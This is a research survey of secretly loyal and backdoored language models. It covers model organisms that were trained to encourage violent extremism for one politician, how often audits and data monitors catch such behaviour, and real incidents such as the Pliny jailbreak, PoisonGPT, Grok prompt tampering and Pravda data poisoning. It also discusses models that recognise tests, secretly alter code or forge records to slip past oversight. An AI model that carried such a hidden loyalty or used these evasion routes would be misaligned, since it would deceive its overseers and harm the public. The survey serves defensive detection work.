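In a study published in May 2026, Lamerton and Roger built the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty from Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models encourage extremists to take action, including violent action, when this would help one particular politician.

The researchers tested the models on conversations written by a different language model from the ones that wrote the training data.

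| Model | Encouraged the user in the right situation | Stayed inactive in the wrong situation | Stayed inactive for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion weights | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion weights | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the loyalty had appeared. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and the other five were false positives. The true activation rates are therefore probably a little below 70%.

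Model size had no visible effect on how often the loyalty activated. In an earlier account of the work, Lamerton and Roger wrote that the larger model's replies were more clearly tied to the politician, so it may still have served its principal better. The smallest models would help extremists of many kinds, which made a specific loyalty hard to identify.

### What the auditors could find

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At level 1, auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that these can include secret loyalties. At level 3 they also knew what kind of situation activated the loyalty. At level 4 they knew the principal but not the situation, and at level 5 they knew both.

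The auditors used five techniques with prompts written in advance, and collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level. At levels 1 to 3, no response revealed the loyalty. The next table gives the results at level 4.

| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
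| Supplying the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue text outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Having it write both sides of a conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest rate, 17%, is five responses out of 30. Lamerton and Roger call detection at this level low, but an auditor may need only one convincing response to start an investigation. Anyone who guessed the right politician and asked these questions would have found at least three revealing answers from each model, and none from the original, untrained models. Guessing the name is harder, and knowing the situation without the name didn't help at all.

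Thirty attempts is also a small sample. A technique with a 9% success rate would still fail on all 30 about 6% of the time.

The researchers then used Petri, an AI agent that holds conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. It ran 20 audits of each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for the trained models were about the same as for the originals. At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three trained models. But they saw behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of audits of the smallest original model, which had no loyalty and was just willing to help.

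To tell loyalty from general compliance, auditors have to replace the principal's name with others and see if the behaviour changes. When the researchers did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, using the prepared prompts with full knowledge, it showed the behaviour 18% of the time for its principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. Petri's scores also differed between the principal and the others on three of four measures.

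The audits may have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. It appeared in about 70% of the test conversations but less often in unscripted conversations with Petri, even though Petri had been told what to look for. Real users' conversations are unscripted too, so a loyalty this narrow might also fail to influence many of the people it was meant to. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable. A more reliable loyalty might also be easier for auditors to detect.

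Audit results also depend on how researchers build the model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases planted in a set of models. Its success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Lamerton and Roger's models don't normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so their auditors lacked a clue that many newer models would provide.

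In a January note, Davidson guessed that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" at the time. The May results weaken that guess but don't directly refute it. He was most concerned about models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, and such models would give auditors more chances to notice than a loyalty confined to conversations with extremists. He already expected that audits would find it very hard to catch loyalties activated by a password.

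### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They mixed poisoned conversations into harmless ones, took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
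|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Someone who read only the top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one in every mixture. Each of those poisoned conversations showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which has no innocent explanation in training data.

These results are less reassuring for a real dataset, where the poisoned share could be far lower. Across the three samples, the monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations expected in them and about 2% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, in a million conversations with 100 poisoned ones, it would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 500 flagged conversations, on average, to find a poisoned one. A better prompt could reduce the false alarms, and some are easy to dismiss. For example, the two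 harmless conversations flagged in the last mixture were sexually or otherwise explicit. An attacker could also use subtler data, as in subliminal learning.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on each of the three mixtures to see whether dilution would weaken the loyalty. The loyalty activated 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the time, from the most to the least poisoned mixture. With 200 test conversations per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three models were at least as selective as the undiluted ones and harder to audit. When auditors knew the principal, no prepared technique revealed the loyalty in more than one response out of 30, and none revealed it in the most diluted model.

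Each model in this experiment saw about 48,000 poisoned samples, counting repeats, and the researchers lowered the poisoned share by adding more harmless conversations. The result therefore suggests that a developer can't remove a loyalty just by adding clean data. It is not evidence that an attacker could succeed with only a few examples.

### How much harder a loyalty is to learn than a backdoor

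Lamerton and Roger also used the same set-up to train a fixed-trigger backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model, with one sentence of praise for the politician as its payload. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training samples, whereas the narrow loyalty needed a file of about 60,000 samples to reach 70%.

They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behaviour. However, besides having a more complicated payload, the loyalty requires the model to recognise a kind of person in a long conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Either difference could account for the extra training.

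The gap is also smaller if the backdoor has to stay hidden. At around 1,000 samples, the backdoor appeared on 21% of inputs without the trigger, which a developer would notice almost immediately. This rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 samples. Measured at that point, the loyalty needed about four times as much training as the backdoor, rather than 60 or 70 times.

Even so, this loyalty is much closer to a backdoor than to the broad loyalty in Davidson's argument. The researchers defined the behaviour in advance, and the models don't look for other ways to help the politician, use tools on his behalf or try to influence later models. They also don't need a strategy for deceiving auditors, because the behaviour doesn't appear unless something in the conversation triggers it.

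Researchers disagree about how difficult the broad kind would be to create. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a general loyalty should require much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. A commenter replied that a language model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. Simply describing the role in a prompt could produce the behaviour. The training data also contains many examples of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hide their aims, so a small amount of training might be enough to bring out a pattern the model has already learned.

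The essay's author accepted that the model wouldn't need to learn these facts, but still thought it would be harder to make the model pursue the goal in new situations. For example, a model that plays a supporter in conversation might not keep doing so during a long programming task. The commenter is probably right that knowledge isn't the obstacle. Neither had tested whether a loyalty learned in one setting carries over to others, and both said it would take an experiment to settle the question.

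In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee considers another difficulty for attackers, that training might instil the wrong loyalty. An attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader might get one that supports authoritarian governments in general, or one that behaves badly everywhere and so is easily detected. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will stop attackers, because the loyalties in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's study behaved as intended. But in the second study, the version trained without near misses activated for the wrong politician in 19% of tests, mostly for politicians similar to the principal. A broader loyalty would be harder to instil precisely, since an attacker can't supply near misses for every situation.

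### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. But he argues that defending against them is "strictly easier" than defending against accidental misalignment, and gives five reasons.

If an attacker has a procedure for creating secretly loyal models, a company with at least as much skill and computing power may be able to run the same procedure, study the results and learn to recognise such models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, and it depends on the company guessing the procedure correctly. *How to train your model organism* gives a reason for caution, since audits that work on one kind of test model may fail on another. An insider could also keep adjusting a loyalty until the model passed the company's audits, so Davidson suggests keeping some details of the audits from staff.

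Banerjee also thinks defenders could catch attackers by reading their conversations with AI systems. He expects an attacker to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work, so the attacker would have to describe the plan in ordinary language. Reading these requests should be easier than checking the output of a system more capable than its overseers. Such monitoring would catch a careless employee, but not an executive who can bypass it or an attacker who uses a model outside the company.

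His third reason is that a loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in another's. A government could give the same task to models from three companies and investigate where they disagree. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all three in the same way, because their developers use similar methods. Banerjee recognises that comparing models would not help if one actor compromised every company, or if one company got so far ahead that no other model could check its work. He considers the second case more likely than not. Loyalties could also spread between companies through shared data. In *Phantom Transfer*, a fondness for the United Kingdom passed from one of Google's Gemma models to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, even though the researchers had removed obvious references to the country.

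Catching an attacker may prevent further attacks. A company can dismiss a disloyal researcher, and prosecutors can charge them, whereas finding one accidentally misaligned model doesn't stop the next training run from producing another. Banerjee accepts that this works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or to remove from a network for good. Investigators must also identify the person responsible, and knowing whom a model favours isn't enough, because an attacker could plant a loyalty to a rival to discredit that rival.

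The last advantage is that few people are plausible principals. Banerjee estimates that about 25 deserve high priority, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies. Including everyone with access to training systems would add another 500 to 2,000. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a hackathon report, shows how such a list could help. The test model denied any loyalty when asked directly, but testers found a double standard when they compared its treatment of the principal with its treatment of similar entities.

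Lamerton and Roger are less optimistic, because auditors may have to test every principal in every plausible situation. With A principals, C situations and 20 conversations for each pair, the number of conversations is

N = 20 × A × C

N is 50,000 for 25 principals and 100 situations, and four million for 2,000 principals. Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search computationally prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. That seems too pessimistic for 25 principals, since a large AI company could easily run 50,000 automated conversations, although people would have to check the suspicious ones. The search could still miss a principal who isn't on the list. It could also miss a loyalty that requires a password, even if auditors tested the right principal in the right situation.

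These advantages strongly suggest that defenders can do more about secret loyalties than about an unknown accidental goal. But they don't show that defenders can do "strictly" more, because a loyal model may have a human accomplice who can alter records, approve exceptions or stop an investigation. An accidentally misaligned model usually has no such accomplice.

### Whether models can scheme for an attacker

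In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. The date is inferred from their report, which describes a February 2026 paper as recent. They also wrote that AI systems can already hide their true intentions from developers. Both statements can be true only if scheming for an attacker takes considerably more than the deception seen in experiments.

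Some of that deception was well known by then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming", a December 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues. In-context scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that is present in the model's prompt or surroundings, without any special training to adopt it.

Later evidence has made the claim about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, out of date. A secretly loyal model that recognised tests as often as GPT-6 Astra recognised Apollo's tests could behave well during audits and wait until it was doing real work to serve its undisclosed principal.

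The Hugging Face breach and simulations by Lynch and colleagues have also made it harder to argue that models lack the necessary agency. The simulations covered at least 14 models from six companies, and in them the researchers saw leading models secretly change code.

None of these models had a trained loyalty, and deceiving people a few times is much easier than hiding a loyalty for months. In October 2025, Banerjee's essay *Secretly loyal AIs* listed skills that a loyal model might use inside a company, such as exploiting gaps in monitoring, forging the history of code changes and producing convincing harmless activity during security checks. A more accurate version of Banerjee and Aarne's judgement for late 2026 is that leading models can recognise tests and carry out short deceptions, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that keeps a broad loyalty hidden through months of monitored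 work.

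## Suspected and demonstrated cases outside the laboratory

Researchers know what they planted in an experimental model, but outside the laboratory people usually start with a strange output and have to work out the cause. They need to ask whether anyone changed the weights, whether the change was deliberate, who stood to gain, and whether there are innocent explanations. The table applies these questions to seven cases. Only PoisonGPT clearly has the structure of model subversion, and its makers built it as a demonstration.

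| Case | Change to the weights | Intent | Who could gain | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Basilisk Venom" (2025) | Unproven | Text published deliberately | Users who want to bypass safeguards | Unproven |
| PoisonGPT (2023) | Yes | Yes | The firm that made it | Demonstration of subversion |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code (2025) | In the weights, if the effect is real | Probably none | Possibly Chinese intelligence | Probably an accidental flaw |
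| Grok 4 and Musk's views (July 2025) | Probably in the weights | None, according to xAI | Elon Musk | Probably an accidental flaw |
| Grok's system prompt (May 2025) | No sign of any | Yes | Unknown | Prompt tampering |
| ByteDance intern (2024) | Alleged | Alleged | The intern, who had a grievance | Sabotage |
| Pravda websites (since 2023) | Unproven | Probable | The Russian government | Suspected attempt |

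### The "Basilisk Venom" claim

In January 2025, a short prompt mentioning Pliny the Liberator made DeepSeek R1 drop its safeguards. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published jailbreaks on GitHub for more than 25 models. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that the prompt worked because R1 had learned from these jailbreaks in training. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", and cite only that article.

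The article doesn't establish this. Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt didn't rely on a live internet connection, but they describe no test with web search switched off, and the prompt told the model to research Pliny's work, which could have triggered a search. They also give no evidence from the training data, which DeepSeek hasn't published, and no results for the same prompt without Pliny's name. Their other argument relies on a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. The timing of R1's release fit that prediction, but it would also have fit if R1 was simply easy to jailbreak.

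At about the same time, Pliny carried out a similar attack that did use web search. It made Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produce obscene lyrics. In a post quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool to find instructions planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified this as indirect prompt injection and added that the same text could poison a model trained on it.

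R1's safeguards were also weak in general. Cisco's automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests it tested. The success rate for OpenAI's o1 was 26%, according to SecurityWeek. An automated search is a much stronger test than one short prompt from a person, so this doesn't prove that any request would have worked on R1. But it makes ordinary susceptibility a good alternative explanation.

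R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could test the claim by running the model offline and replacing Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If the prompt worked only with the real name, R1 must have learned something about Pliny in training. Even then, it might have learned Pliny's reputation from social media and responded accordingly, without having learned from the jailbreaks. Until someone does such tests, the incident is weak evidence that an outsider has backdoored a commercial model.

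### An edited model on Hugging Face

There is no doubt that someone changed the weights of PoisonGPT. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, described how their company, Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published technique called rank-one model editing, which changes a single association by adding the product of two vectors to a weight matrix:

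W′ = W + uvᵀ

Huynh and Hardouin edited a model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from the name of the real group, EleutherAI.

They report that the edit changed the model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, by only 0.1%. ToxiGen is about toxic language, so there was no reason to expect a false fact about the moon to affect the result. Questions on the history of space flight would have been more likely to expose the edit, but no benchmark can cover every fact an attacker might change.

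According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but didn't mention that its makers had rigged it. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted what it had done. Huynh and Hardouin don't report that anyone was deceived, and they used the article to promote their company's forthcoming tool for proving where models come from. The demonstration shows that an altered model could get onto a public platform in 2023, but not how many people would have used it.

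Mithril needed the lookalike name because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models to its page. An intruder who breached the platform, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026, might not need one. But Zeng and colleagues still use Mithril's demonstration as their example of tampering with open-weight models outside the laboratory.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the case that most resembles the 2028 coding-agent scenario. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt. 19% of the code was vulnerable when there was no description, compared with 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement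 banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't have caused the difference.

CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50%, but a rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The study collected 30,250 responses, but only 250 for each of its 121 descriptions, so the result is less certain than the total suggests. If the baseline also had 250 responses, and the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points. A gap of 8.2 points would be fairly strong evidence for a description chosen in advance, but it is weaker for one picked out of 121. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because several topics sensitive in China had the same effect.

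gersonkroiz and a colleague tried several sets of tasks and grading methods but failed to reproduce the finding, as gersonkroiz describes in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They even told the model that it worked for a company promoting Falun Gong. But in one of their experiments, 85% of the code was vulnerable before they added any political reference, which left little room for an increase. They also noted that they weren't security specialists and that CrowdStrike had omitted many details of its method. Their result gives reason to doubt the size of the effect, but doesn't refute it.

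If the effect is real, Chinese intelligence could benefit from flaws in software used by Tibetan or Uyghur groups. But the flaws in CrowdStrike's examples are poorly suited to spying. In one response, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, which was also invalid. In another, it built a website for a Uyghur organisation and left the administrator's page open to everyone. A competent reviewer would notice such mistakes, and an extra flaw in one program out of 12 would not give reliable access to a particular target.

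CrowdStrike also thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. Nobody has tested this explanation, but there is good evidence that R1 learned political restrictions. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning. The insecure code was probably unintentional, so only the refusals, which probably were intended, could count as subversion. Whether they do would depend on how openly DeepSeek disclosed the restrictions.

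### Two incidents with Grok

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The model searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". This is close to what one would expect from a model loyal to its owner.

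Willison thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended. Grok readily output its system prompt, which contained no instruction to consult Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it compared the arguments on both sides at length. For another user, Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". A deliberate loyalty would presumably be more consistent, and its creator would have little reason to let users watch the model search for the principal's views.

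xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had built it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the prompt that Grok should rely on its own analysis. It also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). This suggests that the tendency was in the weights and that the new prompt only held it back.

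Outsiders can't rule out that someone at xAI trained the model to behave this way. Musk benefited whether or not anyone intended it, so his benefiting doesn't show that anyone did. But on the available evidence, an accidental flaw is the better explanation.

The earlier incident, in May 2025, was deliberate. For a few hours, Grok's replies on the social network X repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In one reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics, Grok went on to discuss attacks on white farmers (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). xAI said that an employee had changed the system prompt without authorisation (Arab News, 2025). The company admitted that its review process for such changes "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

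The change was unauthorised and altered what an AI system did, so it fits Banerjee and Aarne's definition of an attack on AI integrity better than their own example, DeepSeek R1, does. But it was not model subversion, because xAI could undo it by restoring the old prompt.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recalls. After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, which makes this kind of tampering easier for outsiders to spot but wouldn't reveal a change to the weights.

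### Sabotage at ByteDance

The most serious public allegations against an insider concern an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a training task and later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to the South China Morning Post. Marketing-Interactive reported that the company told staff the intern had written and modified code to attack a team's training runs in June and July, out of anger over how the team shared its resources.

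People Matters lists allegations that the intern inserted random delays, stopped training sessions, reversed training steps and changed colleagues' weights. The intern also allegedly attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and used what they said to improve the attacks. ByteDance said the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing. The company also rejected rumours that the damage had cost it millions of dollars.

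If the allegations are true, this was sabotage, since the aim was to make colleagues' work fail. One allegation involves a "backdoor" in saved checkpoints, but this was code hidden in the files, not a behaviour the model had learned.

ByteDance investigated because its training runs were going wrong. If someone with the same access had planted a well-made backdoor instead, the company would have had no such warning.

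### Propaganda aimed at training data

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and it published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported.

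In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On one day in April, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding its full list of prompts and counting some answers that had warned users about the claims.

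Nearly all the links to Pravda sites appeared in answers about obscure stories that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used these sites mainly because such "data voids" contained few other sources, and that manipulation wasn't the main cause. But the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. The study was also small, and Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

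All four chatbots could search the web, which matters more for subversion. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page probably found it through search, and its developer can stop this by blocking the site. Neither NewsGuard's figure nor the lower one measures whether propaganda had changed any model's weights.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training data instead. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To find out whether such text reaches a finished model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checked whether it could continue the text from memory. They couldn't usefully do this for Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023. The results for older propaganda were mixed:

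| Source | Presence in Common Crawl | Could the model continue the text? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT | Archived at least 17 times | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese operation | Mostly empty pages | No, except for some press releases |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because their text loads only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts. The Doppelgänger result shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no detectable trace in a model, perhaps because the developer filtered them out. A model that can reproduce an article doesn't necessarily present its claims as true, and later training can change how a model answers. So DFRLab overstates the problem when it writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that only a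 complete retrain can fix a poisoned model.

Even with better tools, a model's false claim would be hard to trace to the Pravda network. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so the model could have learned the claim from the original source. Developers can still remove the network's sites from their training data without proving where a claim came from, as the team behind the multilingual model TildeOpen did.

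The evidence that propaganda in general can affect models is stronger. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched text from media that the Chinese state coordinates. They then gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on such text. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no difference. This probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining, where they would be mixed with far more text from other sources.

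Commercial models show a similar pattern. In 75.3% of comparisons, human raters judged the answer in Chinese more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the answer in English. Waight and colleagues also found that models answered more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is a correlation, and people who write in different languages may hold different views for reasons other than press freedom.

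State media predates language models, and most of it is presumably meant for people. A model that absorbs it becomes biased, but not necessarily because anyone tampered with the model. The Pravda network is a stronger candidate for a case of subversion because its operators may be targeting models. So far, researchers have confirmed that its articles are reaching a major source of training data, but not that they have changed a model.

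### What the public record can support

None of these seven cases is a confirmed, malicious subversion of a widely used model. How reassuring that is depends on how often such attacks come to light. Suppose attackers have subverted N models, and the public learns of each one independently with probability d. The chance that the public learns of none of them is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If each attack has a 50% chance of becoming publicly known, five attacks would all stay hidden only 3% of the time. If the chance is 10%, 28 attacks would all stay hidden about 5% of the time, and if it is 1%, about 300 attacks would all stay hidden equally often. Nobody knows the real chance. It could be low, since a rare trigger can escape ordinary testing and a company that discovers tampering may prefer not to announce it.

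The incidents that became public were mostly conspicuous. Grok brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, training runs failed at ByteDance, and Mithril announced what it had done. Someone who wanted lasting influence over a model would try to avoid such attention, so these incidents are probably a poor guide to careful attacks. But the lack of confirmed careful attacks isn't evidence of hidden ones, because the record would look the same if nobody had ever succeeded.

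The record is better evidence that people have opportunities to subvert models than of how often they do so. An employee got round the controls on a widely used chatbot, an intern allegedly changed the weights of colleagues' models, and propaganda sites have placed tens of thousands of pages in an archive that developers train on. To estimate how often people subvert models, researchers would have to examine a representative sample of released models with methods known to detect planted behaviour.

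## Finding an embedded behaviour in a finished model

An investigator can look for a planted behaviour in a model that somebody else trained by analysing the weights, searching for the trigger, monitoring the model's internal activity or questioning the model. The table lists what each approach requires.

| Approach | What the investigator needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, and usually other models for comparison | A suspicion score, or sometimes part of the trigger |
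| Trigger recovery | The weights and a way to run the model; for some methods, the suspected payload | A candidate trigger |
| Activity probes | Access to internal activity, and a prompt that contains the trigger | An alarm when the behaviour is about to start |
| Audits | Conversations with the model; for some tools, the weights or training data | A description of the suspected behaviour |

A candidate trigger is the most useful of these results because anyone can test it. If adding a phrase to ordinary questions makes a model abusive every time, its owner can confirm the problem without having to trust the detector.

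### TrojAI's hidden tests

IARPA's TrojAI programme ran its detection work as a series of competitions. For each round, a test team trained a set of clean and poisoned models, published some and kept the rest secret. Research teams used the published models to develop detectors, which they submitted as sealed software packages. NIST then ran the packages on the secret models, in virtual machines with no network access. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme wanted detectors that worked automatically, and that people could have inspected the secret models by hand if NIST had sent them out.

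One of the main scores was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score, s, than a randomly chosen clean one:

AUC = P(s_poisoned > s_clean)

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The programme's teams settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. One form of weight analysis treats a model as a long list of numbers. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, puts the remaining differences on a common scale and keeps the 1,000 that best separate known clean models from known poisoned ones. It then estimates

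P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

where T holds the selected numbers from the suspect model, and w and b come from the labelled models. This is fast, and it never requires anyone to run the suspect model. The next table compares its AUC with the best result from any other method.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
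| 13 | Object detection, with more varied models and data | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in round 10, where all the models used one of two network designs and a single dataset. In round 13 the task was the same but the designs and datasets varied more, and the method did little better than guessing.

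ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method, won round 13. Trigger inversion starts from a possible misbehaviour and works backwards to a trigger that causes it. ODSCAN picks a type of object, such as a cat, and a wrong label, such as "dog". It then adjusts a small patch until adding it to images makes the model use the wrong label. If one patch works reliably on many images, the model probably has a backdoor. Existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model to try all the combinations, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds because it drops unpromising combinations early. It also has to check the model's confidence in the wrong label, because some patches make even clean models use the wrong label more than half the time.

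Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as models grew. In a large network, a backdoor's changes to the weights become statistically insignificant. Inversion avoids this problem because it searches for the misbehaviour itself. A weight classifier also learns what poisoned models look like only from its training set, so it can easily misclassify a model that has a new network design or was trained on a new dataset.

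### Why good results didn't carry over

Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods to each new domain. Part of the difficulty is that a search can improve an image patch gradually by making tiny changes to pixels, but in text it has to replace whole words. Many detectors also fitted one round too closely. They coped with different network designs and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data.

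For language models, the most successful TrojAI method was BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It places each token in the vocabulary after a range of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text every time. A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt, but a model that has learned a fixed payload tends to complete it once given the first token. BAIT had a perfect AUC in both versions of TrojAI's round 19.

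BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on models they had poisoned themselves. Their paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reports detection rates from 43% to 92% across three model families. BAIT also assumes that the payload is a fixed piece of text, so it couldn't find a backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program.

Weak backdoors can be much harder to detect than strong ones. In one TrojAI round for language models, where every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC. When the test team tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. In a round on question answering, however, weaker triggers typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that detection depends heavily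 on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. High competition scores therefore probably overstate the chance of finding a less reliable backdoor, such as one planted through web text.

Weight analysis is also harder on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites one detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Larger models are also expensive to train, so researchers have fewer examples to train a detector on. TrojAI didn't cover frontier models with more than 7 billion weights. Newer methods have found backdoors with short, fixed triggers in some larger models. For backdoors of this kind, Reese and colleagues go too far when they conclude that large language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

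### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. They found that poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger, more accurately than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps and needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

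1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the fragments that recur most often, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
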